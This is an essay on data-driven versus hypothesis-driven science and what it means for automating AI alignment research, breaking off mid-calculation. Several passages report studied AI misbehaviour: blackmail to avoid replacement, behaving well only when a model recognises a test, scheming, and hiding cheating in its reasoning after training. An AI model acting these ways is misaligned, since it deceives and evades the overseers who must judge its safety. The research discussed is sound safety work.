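# Data-driven science and the automation of AI alignment research

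## What data-driven science and alignment research are

In data-driven science, researchers start by searching large data sets for patterns instead of testing a hypothesis. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. For years the two subjects had little contact. Philosophers discussed data-driven science mostly in relation to biology and web-scale data, and some enthusiasts announced "the end of theory". Alignment research was a small field within machine learning.

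AI systems have since begun to do alignment research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether language models could help to align themselves. The title refers to AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. Such agents raise the questions of what research is left for people if machines can find patterns and run experiments at scale, and what follows when the research is about the safety of the machines. A wrong result in soil chemistry usually comes to light when somebody builds on it, but an error about the safety of an AI system may be discovered only after people have started using the system.

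### Starting from data or from a hypothesis

An outbreak of disease in a hospital shows how hypothesis-driven and data-driven research differ. In *Scientific Inquiry*, a 1966 textbook chapter, the philosopher Carl Hempel uses the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. Childbed fever killed 8.2 per cent of mothers in the hospital's First Maternity Division in 1844, 6.8 per cent in 1845 and 11.4 per cent in 1846. In the adjacent Second Division, it killed between 2.0 and 2.7 per cent each year.

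Semmelweis considered one conjecture after another. Some people thought that women in the First Division fell ill from fright when they saw a priest walk through the wards behind an attendant with a bell, on his way to dying patients. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to come quietly by another route, but deaths did not fall. Then a colleague died with the same symptoms as the mothers after a student's scalpel punctured his finger during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaveric matter" from the autopsy room on their hands, and ordered the students to wash in chlorinated lime. In 1848 the death rate in the First Division was 1.27 per cent.

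Semmelweis's work was hypothesis-driven. He guessed at an answer and then looked for observations that could refute it. A data-driven team in the same hospital would start by gathering all the hospital's records on each patient (age, address, diet, ward, hour of delivery, attendant). It would then run a program to find whatever was associated with death from fever, with no prior opinion about what that would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* similarly describes researchers taking data as the starting point for inference and trying to do without theoretical preconceptions.

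Geneticists now work this way routinely. In a genome-wide association study, they compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease at a very large number of points, and list the variants that are more common among the ill. They don't need to choose a candidate gene first. Read and Sharma (2021), in *Hypothesis-driven science in large-scale studies*, treat the relation between such studies and hypothesis-driven research as complicated rather than as a simple opposition. Kell (2004) complained that some circles still dismissed a proposal without a hypothesis as a "fishing expedition", or as no science at all, and replied that this misrepresents how scientists arrive at knowledge.

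### Induction, discovery and justification

Inferring a general rule from records of particular cases is called induction. In Hempel's example, every sample of sodium salt tested so far has turned a Bunsen flame yellow, so we infer that all sodium salts do. The premise can be true and the conclusion false, because the next sample may behave differently, whereas in a valid deduction true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

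Tests of a hypothesis have a lopsided logic. Let H be the hypothesis and I something that people should observe if H is true. If I fails to occur, then H is false, and this is a valid deduction:

- If H, then I.
- Not I.
- Therefore, not H.

Semmelweis ruled out the priest as a cause in this way. If the predicted result I does occur, it gives the hypothesis H some support but does not prove it. Semmelweis's hand-washing worked as he had predicted, but his first hypothesis, that matter from corpses was essentially the only source of the disease, was wrong. He and his associates later examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only routine washing, examined twelve other women, eleven of whom died. Living tissue could also be a source of infection.

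None of this explains where a hypothesis comes from. Philosophers still separate the "context of discovery", how somebody arrives at an idea, from the "context of justification", how somebody shows it to be right. Hans Reichenbach introduced these terms in a 1938 book, according to Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society*. Karl Popper separated the two sharply. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he leaves it to psychologists to explain how an idea occurs to a person. For him, the logic of knowledge begins afterwards and concerns whether the idea is testable and whether it contradicts other statements. On this view, a hypothesis is judged the same way whether it came from a dream, an accident with a scalpel or a computer search.

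Philosophers became interested in discovery again in the 1970s. Many now regard it as a kind of reasoning that people can do well or badly, and think there may be useful rules of thumb for it. They still agree with Popper that a good way of finding ideas does not guarantee that the ideas are correct.

### Why nobody can collect "all the facts"

Some writers have presented induction as a complete method for science. On this view, an ideal investigator would record all the facts without selecting among them, classify them without any hypothesis, generalise from them, and only then test further. Hempel calls this the narrow inductivist conception and argues that such an inquiry could never start, because recording all the facts would mean recording even the shape of every grain of sand on every beach.

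Investigators need a hypothesis, not just a problem, to tell which facts are relevant. Hempel's criterion is that a finding is relevant to a hypothesis if the hypothesis implies either that it will occur or that it will not. Semmelweis had the same problem throughout, but the priest's route mattered only to the hypothesis about fright, and hand-washing only to the hypothesis about contamination. Classifying the facts requires a hypothesis too. Semmelweis could have sorted the patients by age, marital status or place of residence and learned nothing about the cause.

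The imaginary data-driven team would do somewhat better than this. Its program might well find that women died more often when medical students attended them than when midwives did, but it could not identify cadaveric matter as the cause, because the records had no column for it. Hempel argues more generally, using atoms and electrons as examples, that scientists state their theories in terms that do not occur in the descriptions of the data, and that no mechanical rule can be expected to supply such terms.

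A mechanical rule works only when someone has already done part of the thinking. A researcher can measure a copper rod at several temperatures and fit a curve, because the rod's length depends on temperature alone. The same routine fails for the volume of a gas under a movable piston, because volume also depends on pressure. The researcher has to supply the hypothesis that temperature is the only relevant variable, since curve-fitting does not produce it.

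Hempel criticized an ideal of inquiry with no selection at all, which few people who work with large data sets would defend. They begin with data that somebody chose to collect, but his objection still applies. He mentions social scientists who turn to census records to check a hypothesis and find that nobody recorded the variable they need.

### What alignment researchers do

A typical task in alignment research is to measure how often a model deceives people or otherwise misbehaves. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes one method called automated auditing. Researchers give an AI agent, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as one where the model under test is a shopping assistant on the dark web or faces imminent shutdown unless humans come to harm. The auditor tries to draw the model into misconduct, and a separate model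 then reads the transcript and grades the tested model's behaviour. Leike considers this measure very imperfect but the best so far.

Once researchers can measure a fault, they can try to train it away. Leike's example is agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own harms people to achieve a goal, for instance by blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's researchers prepared example responses for the model to imitate, along with prompts and reward data for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onwards, the measured rate of agentic misalignment was essentially zero.

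A low rate of misbehaviour can mislead, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. For Claude Opus 4.5, the next model in Leike's account, the team found and removed a training data set that had caused much of this recognition. The final model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, so Leike's best guess is that test recognition has a real effect on the measured rate, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. This interpretation is reasonable, but it is still a guess based on one case.

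Somebody must also judge whether a new model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this judgement an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the new system is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers cannot observe directly whether a powerful model is scheming, because they cannot put it where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Instead they use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the property they care about. These include scores on honesty tests, readings from a model's internal workings, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave.

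### The stages of research

Semmelweis's inquiry and a study of deception in an AI model pass through much the same stages.

| Stage | Childbed fever | Deception in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Ask why more mothers die in one division than in the other | Decide that deception deserves study ahead of other faults |
| Framing it in concepts and measures | Count deaths from the fever as a share of mothers in each division | Define deception and pick a score to stand for it |
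| Designing and running experiments | Reroute the priest; have students wash their hands | Write scenarios, run the auditor, retrain the model, run the auditor again |
| Interpreting results | Decide whether washing worked because it destroyed matter from corpses | Decide whether the model has become more honest or better at recognising tests |
| Combining results | Check that low death rates among street births and under midwives fit the same cause | Weigh audits, internal readings and other evidence in one judgement about release |

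Researchers rarely go through the stages once and in order. Semmelweis went back from interpretation to his hypothesis because of the deaths after the cancer examination, and a team whose audit gives puzzling results may go back to its definition of deception. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides the work into three broader parts. Technical execution corresponds to the experiments in the table. Formalisation, which turns a vague worry into a precise, workable question, corresponds to the framing. Strategic judgement means deciding which directions matter.

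### How people judge the results

If Popper was right that only the tests count, an idea from an AI system is as good as any other, provided somebody can test it. But some research produces ideas that nobody can test, at least not in time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore sorts research into three grades according to how people can evaluate it.

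Carlsmith calls the easiest grade "number-go-up", where a clear quantitative metric shows whether the work succeeded. For example, engineers may try to reduce a language model's error in predicting internet text. Some alignment work is also like this. A team trying to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on coding tests can measure its success with a score.

Carlsmith uses "normal science" to mean research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, including mathematics, whereas Thomas Kuhn used the phrase for work within an accepted framework. Evaluators of normal science in Carlsmith's sense ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, whether an interpretation fits the other data, and what new predictions follow from it. One of his alignment examples is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model not to express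 bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that this hid the model's cheating without removing it. A single number can't establish what the finding means, but other teams can repeat the experiment, vary it and test rival explanations.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging research of this kind, and attributes this to experimental feedback and the availability of formal methods. Neuroscience and economics offer some support for this view. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and both find progress harder.

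"Conceptual research" is work that people must judge by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle it. Philosophy and speculation about the distant future are standard examples. Alignment researchers do conceptual work when they argue that some future kind of AI would scheme, or propose a way to supervise systems that nobody has built yet. Carlsmith also counts the case for a model's safety as partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into a single estimate of risk.

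The grade depends on the checks available when people need to rely on the work, not on how abstract or original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check it against mathematics and observation, so it falls under normal science. Research can also change grade. As models became more capable, researchers became able to test claims about deception that had been purely theoretical. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating work that remains conceptual, and points to persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics.

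Bowkis and colleagues place individual tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from earlier work by Leike. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an alignment experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. An example is judging what a good score on an honesty test implies about how a model will behave after release.

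Fuzziness alone need not cause trouble. People easily recognise a photograph of a bus, though hardly anyone could specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted and gave up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. They place several alignment research tasks in this class: deciding how far a proxy bears on the real question, combining many uncertain results, and steering a whole body of research.

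A project that looks crisp from outside usually contains fuzzy tasks. Automated auditing produces a score, but a person or an AI system first has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present the findings. The score depends on all of these decisions, and readers cannot judge their quality from the score alone.

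## The case that data and search can replace theory

When Hempel argued in 1966 that nobody can collect all the facts, researchers still kept most of their records on paper. By 2008, companies such as Google held so much data that some writers thought science could do without hypotheses. The boldest claim came in *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), by Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the American technology magazine *Wired*. Scientists distrust correlations, he wrote, because two things can go together by coincidence, so they build a model of the underlying mechanism and test it. He thought petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) made this unnecessary: "Correlation is enough." Researchers, he argued, could run statistical algorithms over the data with no hypothesis about what they would find.

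Most of Anderson's examples came from Google. The company ranked web pages by counting links, with no account of why one page was better than another, and matched advertisements to pages without knowing anything about either. His main scientific example was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who began sequencing DNA from the ocean in 2003 and from the air in 2005. Venter discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms. He could not say what they looked like or how they lived, because all he had for each was a sequence unlike any other in the database. The discovery was real, and Venter made it without a hypothesis about any particular organism, but he still had to make the biological assumption that an unfamiliar sequence means an unfamiliar species.

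Anderson may not have believed his own thesis. When Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, asked him about the article later that summer, Anderson answered, "I was going for a reaction," according to Norvig's *All we want are the facts, ma'am*. The article had quoted Norvig as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. Norvig denies having said so and calls the statement silly.

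Norvig's own position is easier to defend. He agrees with Anderson that having vastly more data changes how people do science, because a computer can quickly learn a model that a person would need a long time to derive. But the result is still a model that rests on assumptions. Engineers can build a spelling corrector from data instead of linguists' rules, but they have to assume that small slips are more common than large ones. Even someone who sees 513 heads in 1,000 coin tosses and gives the next toss about a 50 per cent chance of heads assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin.

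### Prediction without causes

Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, described data-intensive science as a "fourth paradigm" shortly before he disappeared at sea in January 2007. His colleagues built on the idea in Microsoft's *The Fourth Paradigm* (2009), a collection of essays edited by Tony Hey, Stewart Tansley and Kristin Tolle. Gray's first three paradigms were experimental, theoretical and computational science, according to a New York Times report excerpted by KDnuggets (2009). He was thus adding to the existing ways of doing science. Microsoft was also modest in describing the book, saying that computers help researchers explore massive data sets and that progress depends on how well researchers work with one another and with technologists.

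Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger go further in *The Rise of Big Data*, a 2013 essay adapted from their book *Big Data*. They want researchers to use all the data instead of a sample, to tolerate errors in exchange for far more data, and often to settle for knowing what happens without knowing why. A random sample of several hundred voters is enough to predict a state's election, but it may include only one or two single women under 30 from a particular ethnic group, too few to predict how that group will vote. In machine translation, IBM made progress in the 1990s with carefully translated Canadian parliamentary records and then stalled, while Google did better with billions of pages of uneven quality.

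Their best example of making predictions without knowing causes is fire prevention in New York. The city received 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings, which are more likely to burn, and had 200 inspectors. A small team combined records on all 900,000 buildings from 19 agencies, including unpaid taxes, ambulance visits and complaints about rats, and compared them with five years of fire records. Inspectors had previously ordered people to leave the building in 13 per cent of their visits. When they used the team's predictions to decide where to go first, the figure rose to 70 per cent.

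The team found that buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had fewer severe fires. A permit alone would not make a building safer, but the inspectors did not need to know what explained the correlation, because they only wanted to know which buildings to visit. A city that wanted to prevent fires by changing its buildings would need to know the causes. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger accept that causes are worth knowing and that correlations can guide the search for them. They also admit that predictions can be wrong, as when Google's system for tracking flu through web searches apparently overestimated the number of cases in late 2012.

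### Finding causes by comparing cases

Wolfgang Pietsch, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Munich, defends a stronger claim, that algorithms can find causes as well as correlations. In *Big Data* (2021), he argues that the most successful algorithms for large data sets perform "variational induction", which means comparing cases under different conditions to see whether the outcome changes with them. Francis Bacon described an early version in 1620, and John Stuart Mill gave the classic account in the nineteenth century.

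Variational induction differs from the induction in Hempel's example of sodium salts, where each further yellow flame adds a little support to the general rule. For Pietsch, testing a thousand more salts in the same way would add little, while a few tests with different burners, temperatures and impurities could show which conditions matter. Canali and Ratti point out that the argument for collecting more data depends on which kind of induction one means.

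Galli (2023), in *Causal Inference from Big Data?*, a critical reply to Pietsch, sets out his two main rules. Both compare two cases with the same background:

- If the condition and the outcome both occur in one case and neither occurs in the other, the condition is causally relevant to the outcome. Mill called this the method of difference.
- If the condition occurs in only one case but the outcome occurs in both, the condition is causally irrelevant. Pietsch calls this the strict method of agreement.

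The rules hold only if the background is homogeneous, meaning roughly that nothing else that could affect the outcome differs between the two cases. The conclusion also applies only to that background, because a condition that makes a difference in one setting may make none in another.

### A classification tree for childbed fever

Pietsch's 2015 paper *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science* shows how an algorithm can do this with a classification tree, which sorts cases by one feature at a time. Suppose the data-driven team in Semmelweis's hospital had the following eight records, which are invented and much tidier than real ones.

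| Case | Attendant came from an autopsy | Attendant washed in chlorinated lime | Priest walked through the ward | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | no | yes | no | no |

At each step the program picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. If a share p of the women in a group has fever, the entropy of the group is

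H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 0 if all the women in the group have the same outcome and 1 if half of them have fever. In the whole table, two women in eight have fever, so H is 0.81.

If the program splits the women by autopsies, it gets one group of four with two fevers (H = 1) and one group of four with none (H = 0). The average H is 0.5, so the split reduces the uncertainty by 0.31 bits. Splitting by washing reduces it by the same amount. Splitting by the priest doesn't reduce it, because one woman in four has fever whether or not he came.

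Autopsies and washing are tied, so the program can start with either. Suppose it starts with autopsies. The women whose attendants had not come from an autopsy are all well, so that group needs no further splitting. Splitting the other four women by whether the attendant washed separates the two with fever from the two without, and the program stops. Its rule is that a woman gets fever if and only if her attendant came from an autopsy and did not wash in chlorinated lime. The program found this rule without anyone first having to suspect autopsies or rule out the priest.

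Mill's methods give the same answer. Cases 1 and 3 differ only in washing, and only the patient whose attendant had not washed has fever, so washing is relevant. Cases 1 and 5 likewise show that the autopsy is relevant. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in the priest, and both women have fever, so the priest is irrelevant. Washing makes no difference between cases 5 and 7, where the attendant had not come from an autopsy. This illustrates why Pietsch ties every causal claim to a background. The tree compares groups instead of pairs, but the two procedures agree here because the table contains every combination of conditions exactly once.

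Pietsch makes the same argument for quantities that vary continuously. In linear regression, a researcher assumes that the relation between two quantities is a straight line, y = ax + b, and uses the data only to estimate a and b. Non-parametric regression needs no such assumption. In one version, the computer keeps all the data and fits a new line for each prediction, giving more weight to nearby points, so it can follow a curve of almost any shape. This method takes far more data and computing than linear regression. With Hempel's copper rod, a researcher could use it without assuming the shape of the curve, but would still have to assume that only temperature mattered.

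### External and internal theory

Pietsch calls the idea of an entirely theory-free science absurd and asks which kinds of theory the algorithms need. A method is externally theory-laden if it depends on assumptions that frame the question, such as which outcome to study and which conditions to record, and internally theory-laden if it depends on assumptions about how those conditions are causally connected. He argues that classification trees and non-parametric regression need a lot of external theory but very little internal theory.

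The team in Vienna made external assumptions when it chose to study fever, to record autopsies, washing and the priest, and to treat each as either present or absent. It made no internal assumptions about which condition caused the fever or how the conditions combined. Semmelweis did make internal assumptions, because he conjectured one mechanism and then another. Andrews (2025) objects that machine learning must draw on concepts or theory before it can infer anything. Pietsch accepts that this is true of framing the problem.

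He compares data-intensive science with exploratory experimentation, a practice that Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian described in 1997. Exploratory experimenters vary one condition after another to see what has an effect, without testing a particular theory. If Semmelweis had worked this way, he might have changed the priest's route, the hand-washing and the hour of the rounds in turn, without expecting any particular change to matter. Exploratory experimenters still need background knowledge to set up their work and interpret the results. The philosopher Kenneth Waters therefore calls their experiments theory-informed but not theory-directed.

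If the comparison is right, data-intensive science uses an old and respectable method. In Pietsch's view, computers now make it possible to apply that method to phenomena with too many interacting conditions for a person to work through. One weakness of the comparison is that experimenters change the conditions themselves, whereas people who analyse large data sets usually have to take the variation they find. Pietsch considers this a difference in practice rather than in principle.

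### What happens when an assumption fails

Pietsch's argument assumes that researchers know all the conditions that might be relevant, describe them in suitable categories, have enough cases to cover the relevant combinations, and are sure that the background stays the same. He admits that scientists rarely know all this in practice. The table shows what can go wrong.

Suppose nobody recorded autopsies. Cases 1 and 5 then look identical, although only one of the women has fever, and the program ends up with a mixed group of four that it cannot divide. The team can see from this that something is missing. But suppose the table also had a column for attendance by medical students, and the students happened to have attended exactly the women in cases 1 to 4. The program would then use "student" in place of "autopsy", and its rule would fit every case, so the team would have no warning. If the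 hospital then replaced the students with doctors who also came straight from autopsies, women would go on getting fever.

The obvious remedy is to record more conditions, but some of them may then match the fever column by chance. With eight cases, the chance that a column of coin tosses matches the fever column exactly, or is its exact opposite, is 2 in 256. Among a thousand irrelevant columns, about eight would therefore predict fever perfectly, and the program would select any of them over the true rule, which needs two columns. With twenty cases, the chance of finding even one such column among the thousand falls to about 1 in 500. Pietsch makes the general point that extra conditions raise the risk of accidental correlations and extra cases lower it. Researchers can also test the rule on records that the program has not used.

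A search can also fail because the data's categories are too coarse. If a clerk had entered routine washing and washing with chlorinated lime under the single heading "washed", some of the women recorded under that heading would have had fever and others not, and the program could not have separated them.

Extra cases do not help if they lack variation. Suppose the priest came on exactly the days when the attendants had been at an autopsy, so the team had only cases like 1, 3, 6 and 8. The columns for autopsies and the priest would then be identical, and a rule based on the priest would fit as well as one based on autopsies. A million more records of the same four kinds would not distinguish the two rules. The real Semmelweis avoided this problem by changing the priest's route.

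Galli bases her main objection on hypothetical data in which two conditions and an outcome are either all present or all absent. One condition may cause both the other condition and the outcome, but the data fit several other arrangements equally well and do not show which way the causation runs. She assumes that the data already include every combination the true causal structure can produce, so collecting more would not help. In her medical example, an algorithm finds three overactive signalling pathways in tumours that respond badly to chemotherapy. The pathways may predict the response well, but any of them could be driving the tumour's growth, accompanying it or resulting from it. Doctors would need experiments to find out which one a drug should target.

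Pietsch, in *Big Data and Causation*, replies that the competing causal models all agree about what makes a difference within the background that the data cover, so researchers have to widen that background to tell the models apart. He imagines an observer from another planet who sees that Anna is wearing her raincoat whenever the street is wet, and suspects that the raincoat makes the street wet. The observer cannot rule this out while Anna is always outdoors, but can once she spends a rainy day indoors without the coat and the street still gets wet.

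This reply works when the missing variation occurs naturally or someone can produce it. It is less help to a doctor choosing a drug target, who wants to change the tumour in a way that none of the recorded cases include. Galli has the stronger argument here, and Pietsch concedes part of it, saying that real algorithms only approximate variational induction and that their models may be good for prediction but not for intervention. Even predictions as impressive as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found causes.

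A change in the background can also overturn a rule that was correct when the team found it. Suppose a ninth woman gets fever although her attendant had not been at an autopsy, had not washed in lime, and worked on a day without the priest. Her record matches case 6, where the woman stayed well. Semmelweis's examination of the cancer patient led to cases like this. The program's rule held only as long as nobody carried infectious matter from a living patient, and the team could not have learned this from the table.

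Pietsch treats variational induction as strictly deterministic, so a single exception shows that the background was not homogeneous. Real hospital records would be full of exceptions, since even in 1846 most mothers in the First Division did not die of the fever. Algorithms can handle exceptions by comparing rates instead of single cases, but this loses the certainty that the method has in the invented table.

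### What a machine could take over

Pietsch has since applied his account to large language models. *Nothing New Under the Sun* describes how developers train such a model by hiding words in a vast collection of texts and adjusting the model until it predicts them better. Because the texts come from so many contexts, the model can learn which preceding words make a difference to the next one. The developers choose the number of layers and other features of the network, but Pietsch argues that these choices frame the inference without assuming anything about language itself. In *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), he compares the model's way of learning to the method of experimenters who vary one circumstance at a time.

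Language models are good evidence that a machine can learn a complex structure that nobody has written down. They also fit his view that data must be plentiful and varied, because their prediction error falls steadily over several orders of magnitude as developers add data, parameters and computing power. It is harder to say whether the models have learned causes, since developers train them on texts that other people happened to write, and Galli's objection applies to those texts as well.

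If Pietsch is right, a machine can take over the search once someone has fixed the question, the variables and the measure of success. Suppose an alignment team wants to know which of ten training data sets teach a model to recognise when it is being tested. An AI agent could train copies of the model on different combinations of the data sets, measure how often each copy recognises a test, and look for a rule that fits the results, without first guessing which data sets are responsible. Unlike someone working from hospital records, the agent could start every copy from the same point, vary only the training data and choose the combinations itself, so two data sets would not have to appear together the way the priest and the autopsies did.

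The search can still become too large. Ten data sets that the agent can include or leave out give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Training a model is expensive, so the agent would have to decide which combinations to try. To choose sensibly, it would again need some internal theory of which data sets are likely to matter or to interact.

Pietsch also expects people to understand less of the results as machines take over more of the process. A person can read the two-part rule about autopsies and washing and see what to do. A rule with thousands of conditions may predict just as well without anyone being able to tell why it works or when it will stop working. However thorough the agent is, it can only find what changes the score it was given. If the team's test-recognition score really measures how often a model mentions tests in its written reasoning, the agent may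 recommend removing the data that taught the model to mention them, which would leave the model just as able to recognise a test.

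## The case that data need theory

An AI agent may search faultlessly and still remove the wrong training data because somebody chose a score that measures the wrong thing. Critics of data-driven science think that every search depends on choices like this, and that people who claim to do without theory are using theory they no longer notice.

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, sets out the argument in full. It has two premises and a conclusion:

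- Every inductive inference needs background assumptions.
- Machine learning is a form of induction.
- Therefore, every inference from machine learning needs background assumptions.

The first premise goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Past cases alone do not guarantee the next one, as with Hempel's sodium salts, and people need some concept of a thing before they can count several observations as cases of it. The second premise follows from how the programs work, since they extract a pattern from training data and apply it to new cases. Some philosophers think machine learning combines induction with deduction, but Andrews replies that even they must admit that it is partly inductive.

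In computer science, David Wolpert proved something similar in his "no free lunch" theorems, published in 1996. In the Vienna hospital example, three yes-or-no conditions give eight kinds of patient. If either all patients of a given kind get fever or none do, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for who falls ill. If the team has records for only five of the eight kinds, eight rules still fit those records. For each missing kind, four of those rules predict fever and four predict health. If all the rules are equally likely, no program can do better on the missing kinds than a coin toss. A classification tree still makes a prediction because it favours rules with few questions, which amounts to assuming that the world is fairly simple.

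This argument shows only that a program needs some assumption, which need not be specific to its subject. A preference for short rules, for example, would be as useful in astronomy as in medicine, and it contains no knowledge of fever. Andrews uses "theory" broadly enough to include the choice of a type of model, so the conclusion is hard to dispute but modest. The argument's practical claim, about what happens when researchers try to keep theory out, is more controversial.

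Andrews calls the wish to keep theory out of science the "theory-free ideal", by analogy with the ideal of a science free of moral and political values. It takes a sensible principle, that scientists should not let their theories settle the result in advance, and turns it into a demand to remove theory altogether. Andrews cites as an example a 2019 report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, which described the standard use of machine learning in science as a search for hidden patterns that ignores where the data came from and what scientists already know. Andrews accepts that most scientists would deny that theory is becoming unnecessary, but thinks that the ideal still affects how they work and apply for funding, while their theoretical assumptions remain unexamined.

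### AlphaFold

Andrews's example of success is AlphaFold 2, a program from the company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, and its folded shape determines what it does in the body. Biologists can easily work out the order of the amino acids from DNA, but predicting the shape is much harder because amino acids far apart on the chain may attract or repel one another. AlphaFold 2 predicts where the atoms will be in three dimensions from the order of the amino acids.

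Its developers used knowledge of proteins at every stage.

| Stage | What the developers put in |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | They treated a folded protein as a network that links amino acids lying close together in space |
| Choosing the data | They used sequences of related proteins from many species, and known structures of similar proteins |
| Designing the model | They built a network for this one task, which refines its picture of the related sequences and its picture of pairs of amino acids together, over 48 blocks |
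| Training | They penalised the model for amino acids facing the wrong way and for chemical bonds with the wrong geometry |
| Evaluating | They compared its predictions with structures found by experiment, in a public contest called CASP14 |

The related sequences help show which amino acids touch in the folded protein. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch, since a change in one may do harm unless the other changes to fit. Biologists had noticed this before AlphaFold, and its developers designed the program to use it. The known structures came from many years of laboratory work by other people.

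Supporters of data-driven science can also cite AlphaFold as evidence for their view. It learned from examples to predict a protein's final shape from its sequence, without being given a rule for doing so, and it doesn't explain how the protein folds. Pietsch could count most of the entries in the table as external theory, meaning theory that frames the question. He would have more trouble classifying the penalty for badly formed bonds that way, because it is based on a claim about how proteins themselves are built.

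AlphaFold is therefore a poor example for Anderson, who thought researchers could stop looking for models. It is weaker evidence for Andrews's claim that such programs succeed because of the concepts their developers put in. To show that, somebody would have to train the same program without the built-in knowledge and see how much worse it did, and Andrews reports no such comparison.

### Cells on a flat page

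Andrews's example of failure comes from single-cell transcriptomics, in which biologists measure how active each gene is in individual cells. A data set may cover thousands of genes in millions of cells, so researchers compress it before they look at it. They commonly reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with one statistical method, then to two with another, either t-SNE or UMAP. They then plot the data, and each dot is a cell and each cluster looks like a type of cell. Supporters recommend the procedure because it handles all the data and needs no prior hypothesis.

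The computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested this procedure in 2021 on data whose shape they already knew. They could not recognise the shape in the plot made with UMAP, which also showed groups that did not exist in the original data. Some distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another. A plot of ten equally different cell types therefore has to place some of them closer together than others. Chari and Pachter recommended that biologists decide in advance which feature of the data they want to preserve, and choose a method that preserves it.

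The biologists who trusted these plots assumed that distance on the page represented similarity between cells. Because they thought the method made no assumptions, they had little reason to check this one. That supports Andrews's view that the theory-free ideal does harm. But Chari and Pachter exposed the problem by testing the method on a case where they knew the right answer. The test required no theory of gene activity, and an enthusiast for data-driven methods could have run it too.

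Andrews also denies that inferences can be more or less theoretical, which, if true, would make Pietsch wrong to say that some methods need only a little internal theory. But AlphaFold and UMAP suggest that inferences do differ in this way. AlphaFold's developers built in a great deal of knowledge about proteins, whereas UMAP treats gene data like any other table of numbers. Andrews is more convincing in saying that AlphaFold's developers knew what they were assuming and that many users of UMAP plots did not.

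### Theories in the filing system

Researchers also inherit assumptions when they use other people's data. In *The challenges of big data biology* (2019), the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli points out that groups of biologists often use one word for different processes, or define the same word differently. Anyone combining their data has to file it under shared terms. The curators of the Gene Ontology, a common vocabulary for what genes do, have had lively debates about how to define "pathogen" and "metabolism". Their decisions affect which records a later researcher will find and which a program will treat as alike.

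Leonelli concludes that the networks of concepts behind such databases "should be viewed as theories". They guide research, and biologists revise them after new discoveries. The case of Semmelweis's colleague shows how labels can affect what a search finds. A clerk would naturally have filed the man's death under wounds and the mothers' deaths under childbed fever, so a program searching the childbed fever records would never have found him. Semmelweis got his main clue by deciding that the man and the mothers had died of the same disease.

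In Leonelli's view, researchers who use a database draw on existing theory but can still be surprised, so the categories do not fix the results. She wants databases to record how people produced and processed the data, and to keep a link to the original tissue or specimen where possible, so that later users can check the choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that research databases often contain mainly the output of well-funded laboratories, in formats that computers handle easily. Adding more data of the same kind does not make such a database more representative.

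### Patterns that arise by chance

Martin Frické writes in the abstract of *Big data and its epistemology* (2015) that "theory is needed at every turn". He grants that big data can give scientists larger samples and cheaper tests of their theories. But he worries that it also encourages them to collect data passively instead of experimenting, and to engage in "hornswoggling", by which he means unsound statistical fiddling.

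It is easy to fiddle without meaning to. Suppose a team has measured 1,000 things that have nothing to do with one another and looks for correlations between them. The number of pairs is

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500.

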